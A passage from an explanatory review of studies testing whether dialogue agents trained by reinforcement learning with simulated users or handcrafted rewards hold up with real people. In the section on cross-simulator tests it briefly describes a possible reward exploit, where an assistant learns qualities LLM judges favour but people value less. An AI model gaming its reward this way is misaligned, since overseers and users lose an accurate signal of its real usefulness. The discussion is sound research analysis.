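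Jaques and colleagues found the same shortfall when they started from another supervised model, which had extra training to follow sentiment and meaning. That model scored 18.59, while the best agent trained from it scored 14.67. In Saleh and colleagues' second trial, which used four ratings, an agent trained by the 2019 offline method scored 11.17, compared with 14.27 for the supervised model.

### One reward at a time

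The researchers also trained eight agents on one signal each, all with the penalty and Ψ-learning.

| Reward used alone | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 15.48 |
| Words shared with the user | 14.60 |
| Users' votes | 14.53 |
| User's positive sentiment | 14.40 |
| User's laughter | 14.28 |
| Asking questions | 14.05 |
| Similarity of meaning | 12.85 |
| Agent's positive sentiment | 12.05 |

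Most of this ranking is uncertain because the margins are about 2 points. The order also changed with the other starting model, where the user's sentiment came first at 15.40 and questions second at 14.71. Direct votes did no better than the automatic scores. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to users voting too rarely to provide a useful signal.

All eight agents scored below the supervised model's 16.03, though the difference for the agent trained to avoid repetition was small enough to be due to chance. All eight scored above the 11.30 of the agent trained by the same method on the combined reward. Different groups of workers probably rated the two sets of agents, so the comparison is imperfect, but it doesn't support the idea that combining rewards makes them safer to optimise.

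Jaques and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to repetition. Diversity had the largest gap of the five ratings, and the trained agents repeated themselves more. They suggest that the agents had too little data and settled on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the logs. The success of the repetition reward fits this explanation.

However, diversity accounts for only 1.40 of the 3.85 points between the supervised model and the best penalised agent, while fluency accounts for 0.95 and empathy for 0.80. Repetition may have lowered the fluency and empathy ratings too, but the trial doesn't separate the effects. There is also little sign that more data helped. The agents in the 2019 experiments learned from 14,232 pairs, and the best fell 3.92 points short of its starting model, almost the same as the shortfall with 45,179 pairs. The starting models differed,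 so only an experiment that varied the amount of data for one model could settle this. The researchers also acknowledge that their rewards probably don't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

### Choosing a reply instead of writing one

A policy that only selects among finished replies can't assemble a malformed question word by word. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) describe such a policy for MILABOT, their entry in Amazon's Alexa Prize, a university competition announced in 2016. MILABOT's components, which include templates, retrieval models and neural networks that write replies, can each propose a reply, and the policy picks one. The researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning on crowdsourced data and conversations with real users.

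Members of the public tested it. According to *Conversational AI* (2018), the competition released its chatbots to Alexa's general user base, and the organisers expected its goal of 20-minute conversations to take several years to reach. Serban and colleagues ran A/B tests, which compare results from users given different systems, and found that their system performed significantly better than many competing systems.

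This is a success for reinforcement learning with real users, but the conditions were very different from those of the 2016 chatbots. The policy chose from a short list of replies, and the training data came from people. The result is therefore weak evidence about handcrafted rewards or simulated users, though it suggests that not every way of training a chatbot leads to the poor ratings that word-by-word agents received.

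### Changing only the simulated user

Modern language models start out fluent, so researchers can test more directly whether training with a simulated user helps. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Joseph Suh and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter assistant, and changed only the simulated user.

All the main simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest role-playing simulator had a prompt describing the user's role and goal. A second version opened with a real user's message, and a third added a personality trait, such as impatience. The researchers trained the fine-tuned simulator on the user side of about 269,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT models.

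Conversations lasted up to five exchanges. Two language models then scored each whole conversation from 0 to 10 against a rubric, and the average of their scores was the reward. The judges were given the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the messages.

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic they could plausibly want to write about and answered a few questions about it beforehand, such as who the audience was. At every turn, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices in total.

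| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against starting model | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against starting model | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to both the starting model and the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator. They had no clear preference between the other two. Participants often described the preferred assistant's writing as natural and personal, though some found it too long. They liked how thorough and structured the role-play-trained assistant's drafts were, but often called them stiff or full of bullet points.

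### What the cross-simulator test missed

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The table gives the judges' scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The last row gives scores with a second simulator, which was fine-tuned on people's later conversations with other models and was not used to train any assistant.

| Test user | Starting model | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
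|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants were practically equal when tested with the role-playing simulator but almost 10 points apart with the second fine-tuned simulator, so a test using only the role-playing simulator would have missed the difference that people later noticed. The gap between the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and one trained with a role-playing simulator also grew as conversations with the fine-tuned user went on, probably because the latter's training had never included such difficult follow-up messages.

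The table correctly predicts which trained assistant people would prefer, but it also predicts a gain that people didn't see. With the second fine-tuned simulator, the role-play-trained assistant scored 11.9 points higher than the starting model, while people were evenly divided between the two. Overfitting to the role-playing simulator can't fully explain this, because the gain remained when the simulator changed. Real users may differ from both fine-tuned simulators, or the judges may reward qualities that people care less about, such as thorough drafts with a clean structure. The participants' comments give some support to the second explanation, which would be a reward exploit.

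### How far the result extends

The human trial included only the simplest role-playing simulator. The assistant trained with this simulator beat the starting model 55.4% of the time on WildBench, a benchmark built from 1,024 real conversations, with a separate set of language models judging the replies. Starting from real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding personalities raised it to 61.3%, compared with 68.4% for the fine-tuned simulator. A better role-playing simulator might have produced a gain that people noticed.

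A larger model might not have helped. Replacing the role-playing model with a newer one of 32 billion parameters gave 63.3%, which was not a significant improvement, while a fine-tuned simulator of the same size reached 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but doesn't behave more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more from real users' messages.

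The choice of writing tasks probably favoured the fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, its advantage over the simplest role-playing simulator was largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the judges' criteria, and there was no significant difference in mathematics and programming. The assistant was also very small by 2026 standards, and all the data were in English. The researchers trained only one assistant per simulator, so the intervals in the human trial reflect variation between participants but not between training runs.

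### Why *CollabLLM* found a gain

*CollabLLM* (2025) reported that training an assistant with a role-playing simulator improved its results with people, which seems to contradict the 50.6%. Differences in the type of simulator or the task don't explain this. Suh and colleagues class *CollabLLM*'s simulator with their own simplest version, and they modelled their human study on *CollabLLM*'s. Both studies asked people to write something with the assistant's help.

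The two studies collected people's judgments differently. In *CollabLLM*, participants periodically rated their last three exchanges with one assistant from 1 to 10. The rating form's description of a good score mentions follow-up questions that move the document forward. In Suh and colleagues' study, participants chose between two assistants' replies at each turn, and both assistants then continued from the chosen reply.

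The side-by-side method can hide the benefit of a good question, so the same assistant could win in a study that uses separate conversations and lose in a side-by-side study. In an invented example, assistant A first asks who the audience is, which people rate 6, and then writes two drafts rated 8. Assistant B writes three drafts rated 7. In separate conversations, A averages 7.3 and B averages 7. Side by side, people choose B's first draft over A's question, so nobody tells A who the audience is. If the next two drafts from each assistant are then equally good, A wins only a third of the choices, counting ties as half. If people do choose A's question, B also sees the answer and can write a better draft.

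This explanation holds only if the assistant trained with role-play learned to ask useful questions. Participants in Suh and colleagues' study mostly praised its complete drafts, so it may have learned something else. The experiment kept the rubric, judges, training method and starting model fixed, which isolates the effect of the simulator but doesn't rule out gains from role-play with a different combination of these. For example, a reward that gives more credit to early questions might produce a more collaborative assistant with the same simulator.

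The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. The interval around 50.6% extends to 54.9%, so a modest improvement is possible, and a rating scale might detect it even though a series of close choices did not. If people rated Suh and colleagues' assistants in separate conversations, using *CollabLLM*'s form, the results would show how much of the difference comes from the measurement method.

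## Task-oriented agents tested with human users

When an agent has a defined task, researchers can tell people what to book or find out and then check whether they managed it. Results from simulation may fail to carry over to people in three ways. The agent may succeed less often with people than it did in simulation. The ranking of agents may change, so the best one in simulation isn't the best with people. Or the training may leave the agent worse with people than it was before. Developers can still use a simulator to choose among agents if it overstates every agent's success by 20 points, but not if it ranks them wrongly.

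A few agents learned their task from people, without a simulator. Their results show what a task reward can achieve with real users and how large a shortfall can occur without simulation.

### Learning from telephone callers

NJFun was a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. It asked for a type of activity, a place and a time of day, and then searched a database. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues trained it on calls from 54 AT&T employees and tested it with 21 others. Each caller had six tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning.

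With so few callers, the researchers had to limit what the agent could learn. They described each moment of a call by seven features, such as the speech recogniser's confidence, which gave 62 possible states. In 42 of these states the agent had two options. In some it could ask an open or a more restrictive question, and in others it could confirm an answer or move on. This still left 2⁴², or about four trillion, possible policies. During training the agent chose between the two options at random. Both were always sensible, so callers could complete their tasks while the agent explored.

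From the 311 training calls, Singh and colleagues counted how often each action a in state s led to each next state s′, and then computed

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a)·max Q(s′,a′)

where P is the observed frequency and R the average immediate reward. A call earned +1 if the agent searched for exactly the activity, place and time in the task, and −1 otherwise. The learned policy started with an open question and became more restrictive when it had to ask again. It mostly confirmed answers when the recogniser's confidence was low.

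The completion rate rose from 52% in training to 64% in the test (p = 0.059). A score that gave partial credit improved significantly. Callers' ratings of how easy the system was, how well it understood them and whether they would use it again did not change significantly.

The 52% came from random choices, which are a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues also compared the learned policy with five standard designs, using the training calls that followed each one. The learned policy did significantly better than some of them, but not better than a policy that always asked open questions and always confirmed. That last comparison used only 12 calls for one policy and 11 for the other.

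The change in task completion also varied with callers' experience of the system. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though that drop could be due to chance. Two thirds of the tasks came after callers had practised, so the policy may have suited experienced callers better than new ones. Even when an agent is trained on real users, they may differ from the people who use the agent later.

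The table of frequencies was itself a small model of the callers, and it overestimated the learned policy's completion rate. An average reward of R corresponds to a completion rate of (1 + R)/2. The model predicted a reward of 0.534, or 77% completion, but the rate among new callers was 64%. As with plain Q-learning, choosing the highest of many estimates favours those that are too high. Some of the 13-point gap may be chance, but this kind of shortfall can occur even without a simulated user.

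### A policy trained by 252 people

*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) trained a telephone system from scratch to help callers find restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. Over 24 days, 252 people recruited online made 2,960 calls. After each call they pressed 1 if they thought they had completed the assigned task and 0 if not. The reward was the usual 20 points for success minus the length of the dialogue, with success determined by the caller's rating.

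Gašić and colleagues used a Gaussian process to learn from so few calls. This statistical method assumes that similar situations have similar values, so each call improves many estimates at once. It estimates the return for every action and the uncertainty of that estimate. The agent drew a random value from each action's distribution and took the action with the highest draw.

Suppose confirming has an estimated return of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and offering a venue has an estimated return of 8 with a standard deviation of 3. The agent will offer a venue about a quarter of the time, because that might be the better action. An action with an estimate of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 will almost never be chosen. The agent therefore spares callers most of the actions that are probably bad according to its estimates.

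The problem also had to be small, so the policy received only a four-part summary of the belief state and chose among eleven actions. *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013) describes this low dimensionality as a limitation of the early studies.

For comparison, the researchers had people make 466 calls to a policy trained on a user simulator. Its success rate was not significantly different from that of the policy trained by people after 680 calls. The table covers the whole trial, including the early calls in which the agent was still learning.

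| | Random policy | Learning from people | Trained on simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Rated successful by the caller | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Rated successful, if fully completed | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Rated successful, if not fully completed | 26% | 57% | 68% |

This is good evidence for simulator training, since the policy was trained without human users and did as well as one that had learned from hundreds of people. But the simulator had taken several person-years to develop, and Gašić and colleagues suggest that it matched real users closely. They don't compare the policy's success with people to its success in simulation, so the trial shows that the policy worked with people but not how much performance it lost in the move from simulation.

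The simulator-trained policy had a slight advantage because the speech recogniser got 20.9% of words wrong in its calls, compared with 22.9% in calls handled by the policy learning from people. When the researchers took the error rate into account, the second-half version of the policy learning from people was still indistinguishable from the simulator-trained one.

### Callers who were too easily satisfied

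The last row of the table shows a problem with learning from people's ratings. As the agent became more sensible, callers were more likely to report success when they hadn't obtained everything the task required. Many forgot part of the task. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) give the example of a user who should ask for a restaurant's phone number and address but asks only for the number. He gets everything he asked for and reports success, but the task check records a failure.

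These ratings make the reward less sensitive to whether the task was completed. In the calls that trained the agent, a fully completed task earned 20·0.94 = 18.8 points on average before the deduction for length, and an incomplete one earned 20·0.57 = 11.4. The difference is 7.4 points, whereas a perfect check of completion would give 20. An extra question that lowers the reward by one point is therefore worth asking only if it raises the chance of completion by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 5 under a perfect check. If callers rate 68% of incomplete calls as successes, the threshold rises to 19 percentage points. This calculation assumes that callers are equally generous about every kind of omission, but it suggests why an agent might stop learning to prevent its remaining failures.

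In simulation, Gašić and colleagues found that giving the agent the wrong reward 30% of the time did much more damage than errors of up to 50% in understanding the user. In the human trial, the agent's success rate fluctuated over about 1,500 calls and never settled. The ratings and completion rates diverged after about that many calls.

### Asking only when unsure

Real callers often won't stay on the line to give a rating, and outside an experiment nobody knows their goal. Su and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict whether the user would call the dialogue a success. A neural network turned each dialogue into a list of 64 numbers, and a Gaussian process estimated a score μ for it with variance σ². The predicted probability of success was

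p = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p was between 15% and 85%, the system asked the user. Otherwise it used its own prediction as the reward. For the first 50 dialogues it used a wider band, starting by asking everyone.

Greater uncertainty moves p closer to one half. When μ = 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, p is 92% and the system doesn't ask the user for a rating. If the standard deviation rises to 2, p falls to 75% and the system asks. The model also allows for noise in the ratings, so one careless rating has less influence.

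Su and colleagues trained three policies this way, each on 850 calls from crowd workers to the Cambridge restaurant service. The system asked for 454 ratings in 2,550 calls, or about 150 per policy, which is 82% fewer than if it had asked every time. Between the 400th and 500th calls, users rated 91.7% of its dialogues successful, compared with 90.7% for a system that always asked for a rating, but the difference was not significant. Between the 500th and 850th calls, the figures were 90.9% and 87.1%, a significant difference.

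An older way to handle inaccurate user ratings was to keep only the calls in which the user's rating agreed with a check of the assigned task. This method needed about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones, and its success rate was 85.0%.

A fourth system learned its policy from people but used a success estimator trained on 1,000 simulated dialogues. It reached 89.0%, not significantly different from the 91.7%. Only the estimator was trained in simulation, so this result shows that the simulated reward carried over fairly well to human users. Su, Gašić and Young (2018) likewise reported that estimators were effective whether they were learned in advance or during the calls.

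Among the calls for which the system didn't ask, users considered 204 to be failures, but the learned estimator recognised only 52% of them and rewarded the other 98 or so as successes. All the success rates are also based on users' own ratings, which had proved too generous in 2011. The system also used human data besides the ratings, since the network that summarised the dialogues was trained on 8,565 earlier calls.

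### *Deep Dyna-Q* with people

Peng and colleagues ran their film-booking experiment twice, once with the rule-based simulator as the user and once with volunteers from Microsoft Research. The volunteers could give up at any time, which counted as a failure. Otherwise they reported whether the agent had booked the right tickets. The table shows success rates after 100 and 200 rounds of training (epochs). K is again the number of world-model dialogues for each dialogue with the user.

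| Agent | Simulator, 100 | People, 100 | Simulator, 200 | People, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a world model | 42.6% | 0.0% | 53.1% | 45.5% |
| *Deep Dyna-Q*, K = 5 | 60.6% | 46.2% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| *Deep Dyna-Q*, K = 10 | 66.2% | 55.6% | 76.6% | 73.3% |

Every agent did worse with people than with the simulator, and the ranking stayed the same. People were harder to learn from, but the results don't test whether simulator training carries over to them, because the agents in the "people" columns had also learned from people. The final column is hard to interpret because each run with people produced only 150 dialogues, and the paper elsewhere equates an epoch with one real dialogue.

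The agent that scored 0% kept asking for the cinema and the time because it couldn't respond properly when users answered with a question of their own. Its conversations averaged 39.4 turns out of a possible 40, which means few of these volunteers can have given up early, though paying customers might have been less patient.

Two later versions of the method provide a better test. *Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q* (2018) took three agents from its simulation experiments and had people use them without knowing which was which. The agents ranked in the same order as in simulation, and plain Q-learning's performance dropped the most because its long dialogues led more users to give up. *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* reports the same agreement between simulated and human results, including after the researchers extended the task.

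Impatient users can widen the gap between agents without changing their ranking. Suppose users have a 3% chance of leaving at each of their turns. An agent that needs 15 user turns then loses 37% of its dialogues before the end, while one that needs 10 loses 26%. These losses would not appear in tests with a simulated user who always stays.

### One agent, three success rates

The same agent can have very different success rates depending on how researchers test it. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) assembled 16 complete systems from published components for the MultiWOZ tasks, which include finding restaurants and trains. An agenda-based simulator tested the systems on 1,000 goals, and then 100 crowd workers tested each of five systems. The workers judged success themselves and rated the system's language understanding from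 1 to 5.

Two of the five contained Zhao and colleagues' whole-reply agent. It had reached 79.2% success on recorded dialogues, where its mistakes couldn't affect what the user said next. In the table, "separate" means one component identifies what the user means and rules then update the record of the conversation, while "combined" means one network does both.

| Language understanding | Choice of reply | Success with simulator | Success with people | Understanding rating |
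|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Handwritten rules | 80.9% | 62% | 3.62 |
| One network for everything | Same network | 48.5% | 23% | 2.61 |
| Separate | Zhao and colleagues' agent | 47.7% | 23% | 2.36 |
| Combined | Zhao and colleagues' agent | 40.4% | 14% | 2.17 |
| Combined | Handwritten rules | 27.8% | 27% | 2.85 |

Zhao and colleagues' agent fell from 79.2% on recordings to 47.7% with simulated users and 23% with people, even with the better language understanding.

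A single component's score could also be a poor guide to how well the whole system performed. A network that wrote the system's sentences had a BLEU score of 51.6, compared with 33.1 for a component that retrieved sentences from the recordings. Yet putting the network into the best system reduced its simulated success from 80.9% to 43.0%. The network more often left out required details or added unnecessary ones, and Takanobu and colleagues think avoiding these errors matters more than matching the recorded wording.

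The ranking also changed. The system with combined understanding and handwritten rules came last of the five in simulation but second with people. Replacing its rules with Zhao and colleagues' agent raised simulated success from 27.8% to 40.4%, but success with people was 14% instead of 27%. Of the three systems that ranked above the rule-based one in simulation but below it with people, this is the only one where the difference with people (13 points) exceeds the margin of error (about 11 points). The evidence is weaker than that suggests because this comparison was picked out after seeing the results.

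Takanobu and colleagues conclude that simulation correlates moderately with human evaluation, with coefficients between 0.46 and 0.72 for the individual systems. Across the five systems, the correlation between average success rates is 0.84, but it falls to −0.30 when the best system is excluded. Simulation therefore distinguished the one system that was far ahead but did little to rank the other four.

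The wording of the replies may explain the reversal. The simulator converts each reply into dialogue acts, so an awkward sentence does no harm if it contains the right details, whereas a person has to make sense of it. The lower ratings for Zhao and colleagues' agent fit this explanation but don't prove it.

### Were the policies to blame?

A policy can have a lower success rate with people than with its simulator even if it hasn't exploited the simulator. The best system in Takanobu and colleagues' trial had a handwritten policy rather than a learned one that could have overfitted, but its success rate still fell from 80.9% with the simulator to 62% with people. The researchers attribute such drops mainly to the variety of human language, since both the systems and the simulator were built on the same limited recordings.

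The measure of success also changed, from a program's check to the workers' judgment. If the workers were as generous as the callers in Cambridge, the true drop was larger than the measured one. But the simulator can misread the system's replies and make a good conversation fail, which might help explain why the last system in the table did almost as well with people as with the simulator.

Separating these causes would take at least four tests, in which a learned policy and a handwritten one are each tried with simulated and real users, using the same language components. Takanobu and colleagues' systems come close to this. Among those with separate language understanding, the system with a handwritten policy lost 18.9 points and the one with Zhao and colleagues' agent lost 24.7. Only the extra 5.8 points could reflect the learned policy, and this difference is well within the margin of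 error. Zhao and colleagues' agent also writes its own sentences, so even a clear difference couldn't have been attributed to its policy alone. The end-to-end network lost 25.5 points, slightly more than the system with Zhao and colleagues' agent, which was trained by reinforcement learning.

Speech recognition adds another source of error in telephone trials. It can't have hidden much of a difference in the Cambridge comparison, because error rates were similar and the researchers adjusted for them. Kreyssig and colleagues' human trial also used a speech recogniser, with no separate test using typed input.

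### Lower success, changed rankings and outright failure

Lower success with people is the best documented of the three outcomes. All five of Takanobu and colleagues' systems succeeded less often with people, though the drop was barely present for one, and so did the policies that Kreyssig and colleagues had trained on their neural simulator. But some of Shi and colleagues' agents did better with people than they did on average with six simulators.

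There is also weaker evidence that agents can rank differently with people than with simulators. Shi and colleagues' agent with the highest score on its own simulator came second to last with people, and Takanobu and colleagues found that two policies switched order. The order stayed the same in the *Deep Dyna-Q* experiments, but those agents differed mainly in how efficiently they had learned, so the weaker ones were probably just less developed versions of the better ones. A simulator can rank such agents correctly and still fail to rank agents with different designs.

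None of these trials shows that simulator training left a task-oriented assistant worse with people than it was at the start. The simulator-trained policy in Cambridge completed 3.6 times as many tasks as the random one. Zhao and colleagues' agent did badly in both human tests, but people never tested the version from before reinforcement learning, so its low scores don't show that training harmed it. The closest documented case is Lewis and colleagues' negotiators, whose average score with people fell after training with a simulated partner.

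The published trials may understate this risk. Human tests are expensive, so researchers usually reserve them for agents that already look good. Takanobu and colleagues chose their five from the systems of different designs that performed best in simulation. A badly overfitted policy would pass that selection, but if it failed visibly in a pilot, it might never appear in a paper.

### Tool-using agents in 2026

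There appears to be no published trial from 2025 or 2026 in which people used a tool-using agent trained with simulated users. *Not Every User Says It All* and *MIMESIS* both train such agents, but their evidence that the training carries over comes from other simulators. The closest human test is in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, but its assistants helped people write and had no database to change.

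*MIMESIS* compares simulated with real customers for an agent it didn't train. On *τ-bench*, it reports a success rate of 63.6% for a GPT-5.5 agent with people, and 82.4% to 84.4% with leading commercial models as customers. With two small general models as customers, the rate was about 15 to 16 points lower than with people. With simulators trained specifically to imitate users, it came within 10.3 points of the rate with people.

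The gap of about 20 points with the commercial models may be overstated. The 63.6% is the same figure that Zhou and colleagues reported for people using a GPT-5.2 agent. If it comes from their trial, the people used an older agent than the simulators did, and some of the gap reflects the newer agent's ability. When Zhou and colleagues used the same agent throughout, the easiest simulator raised the success rate by 14.2 points.
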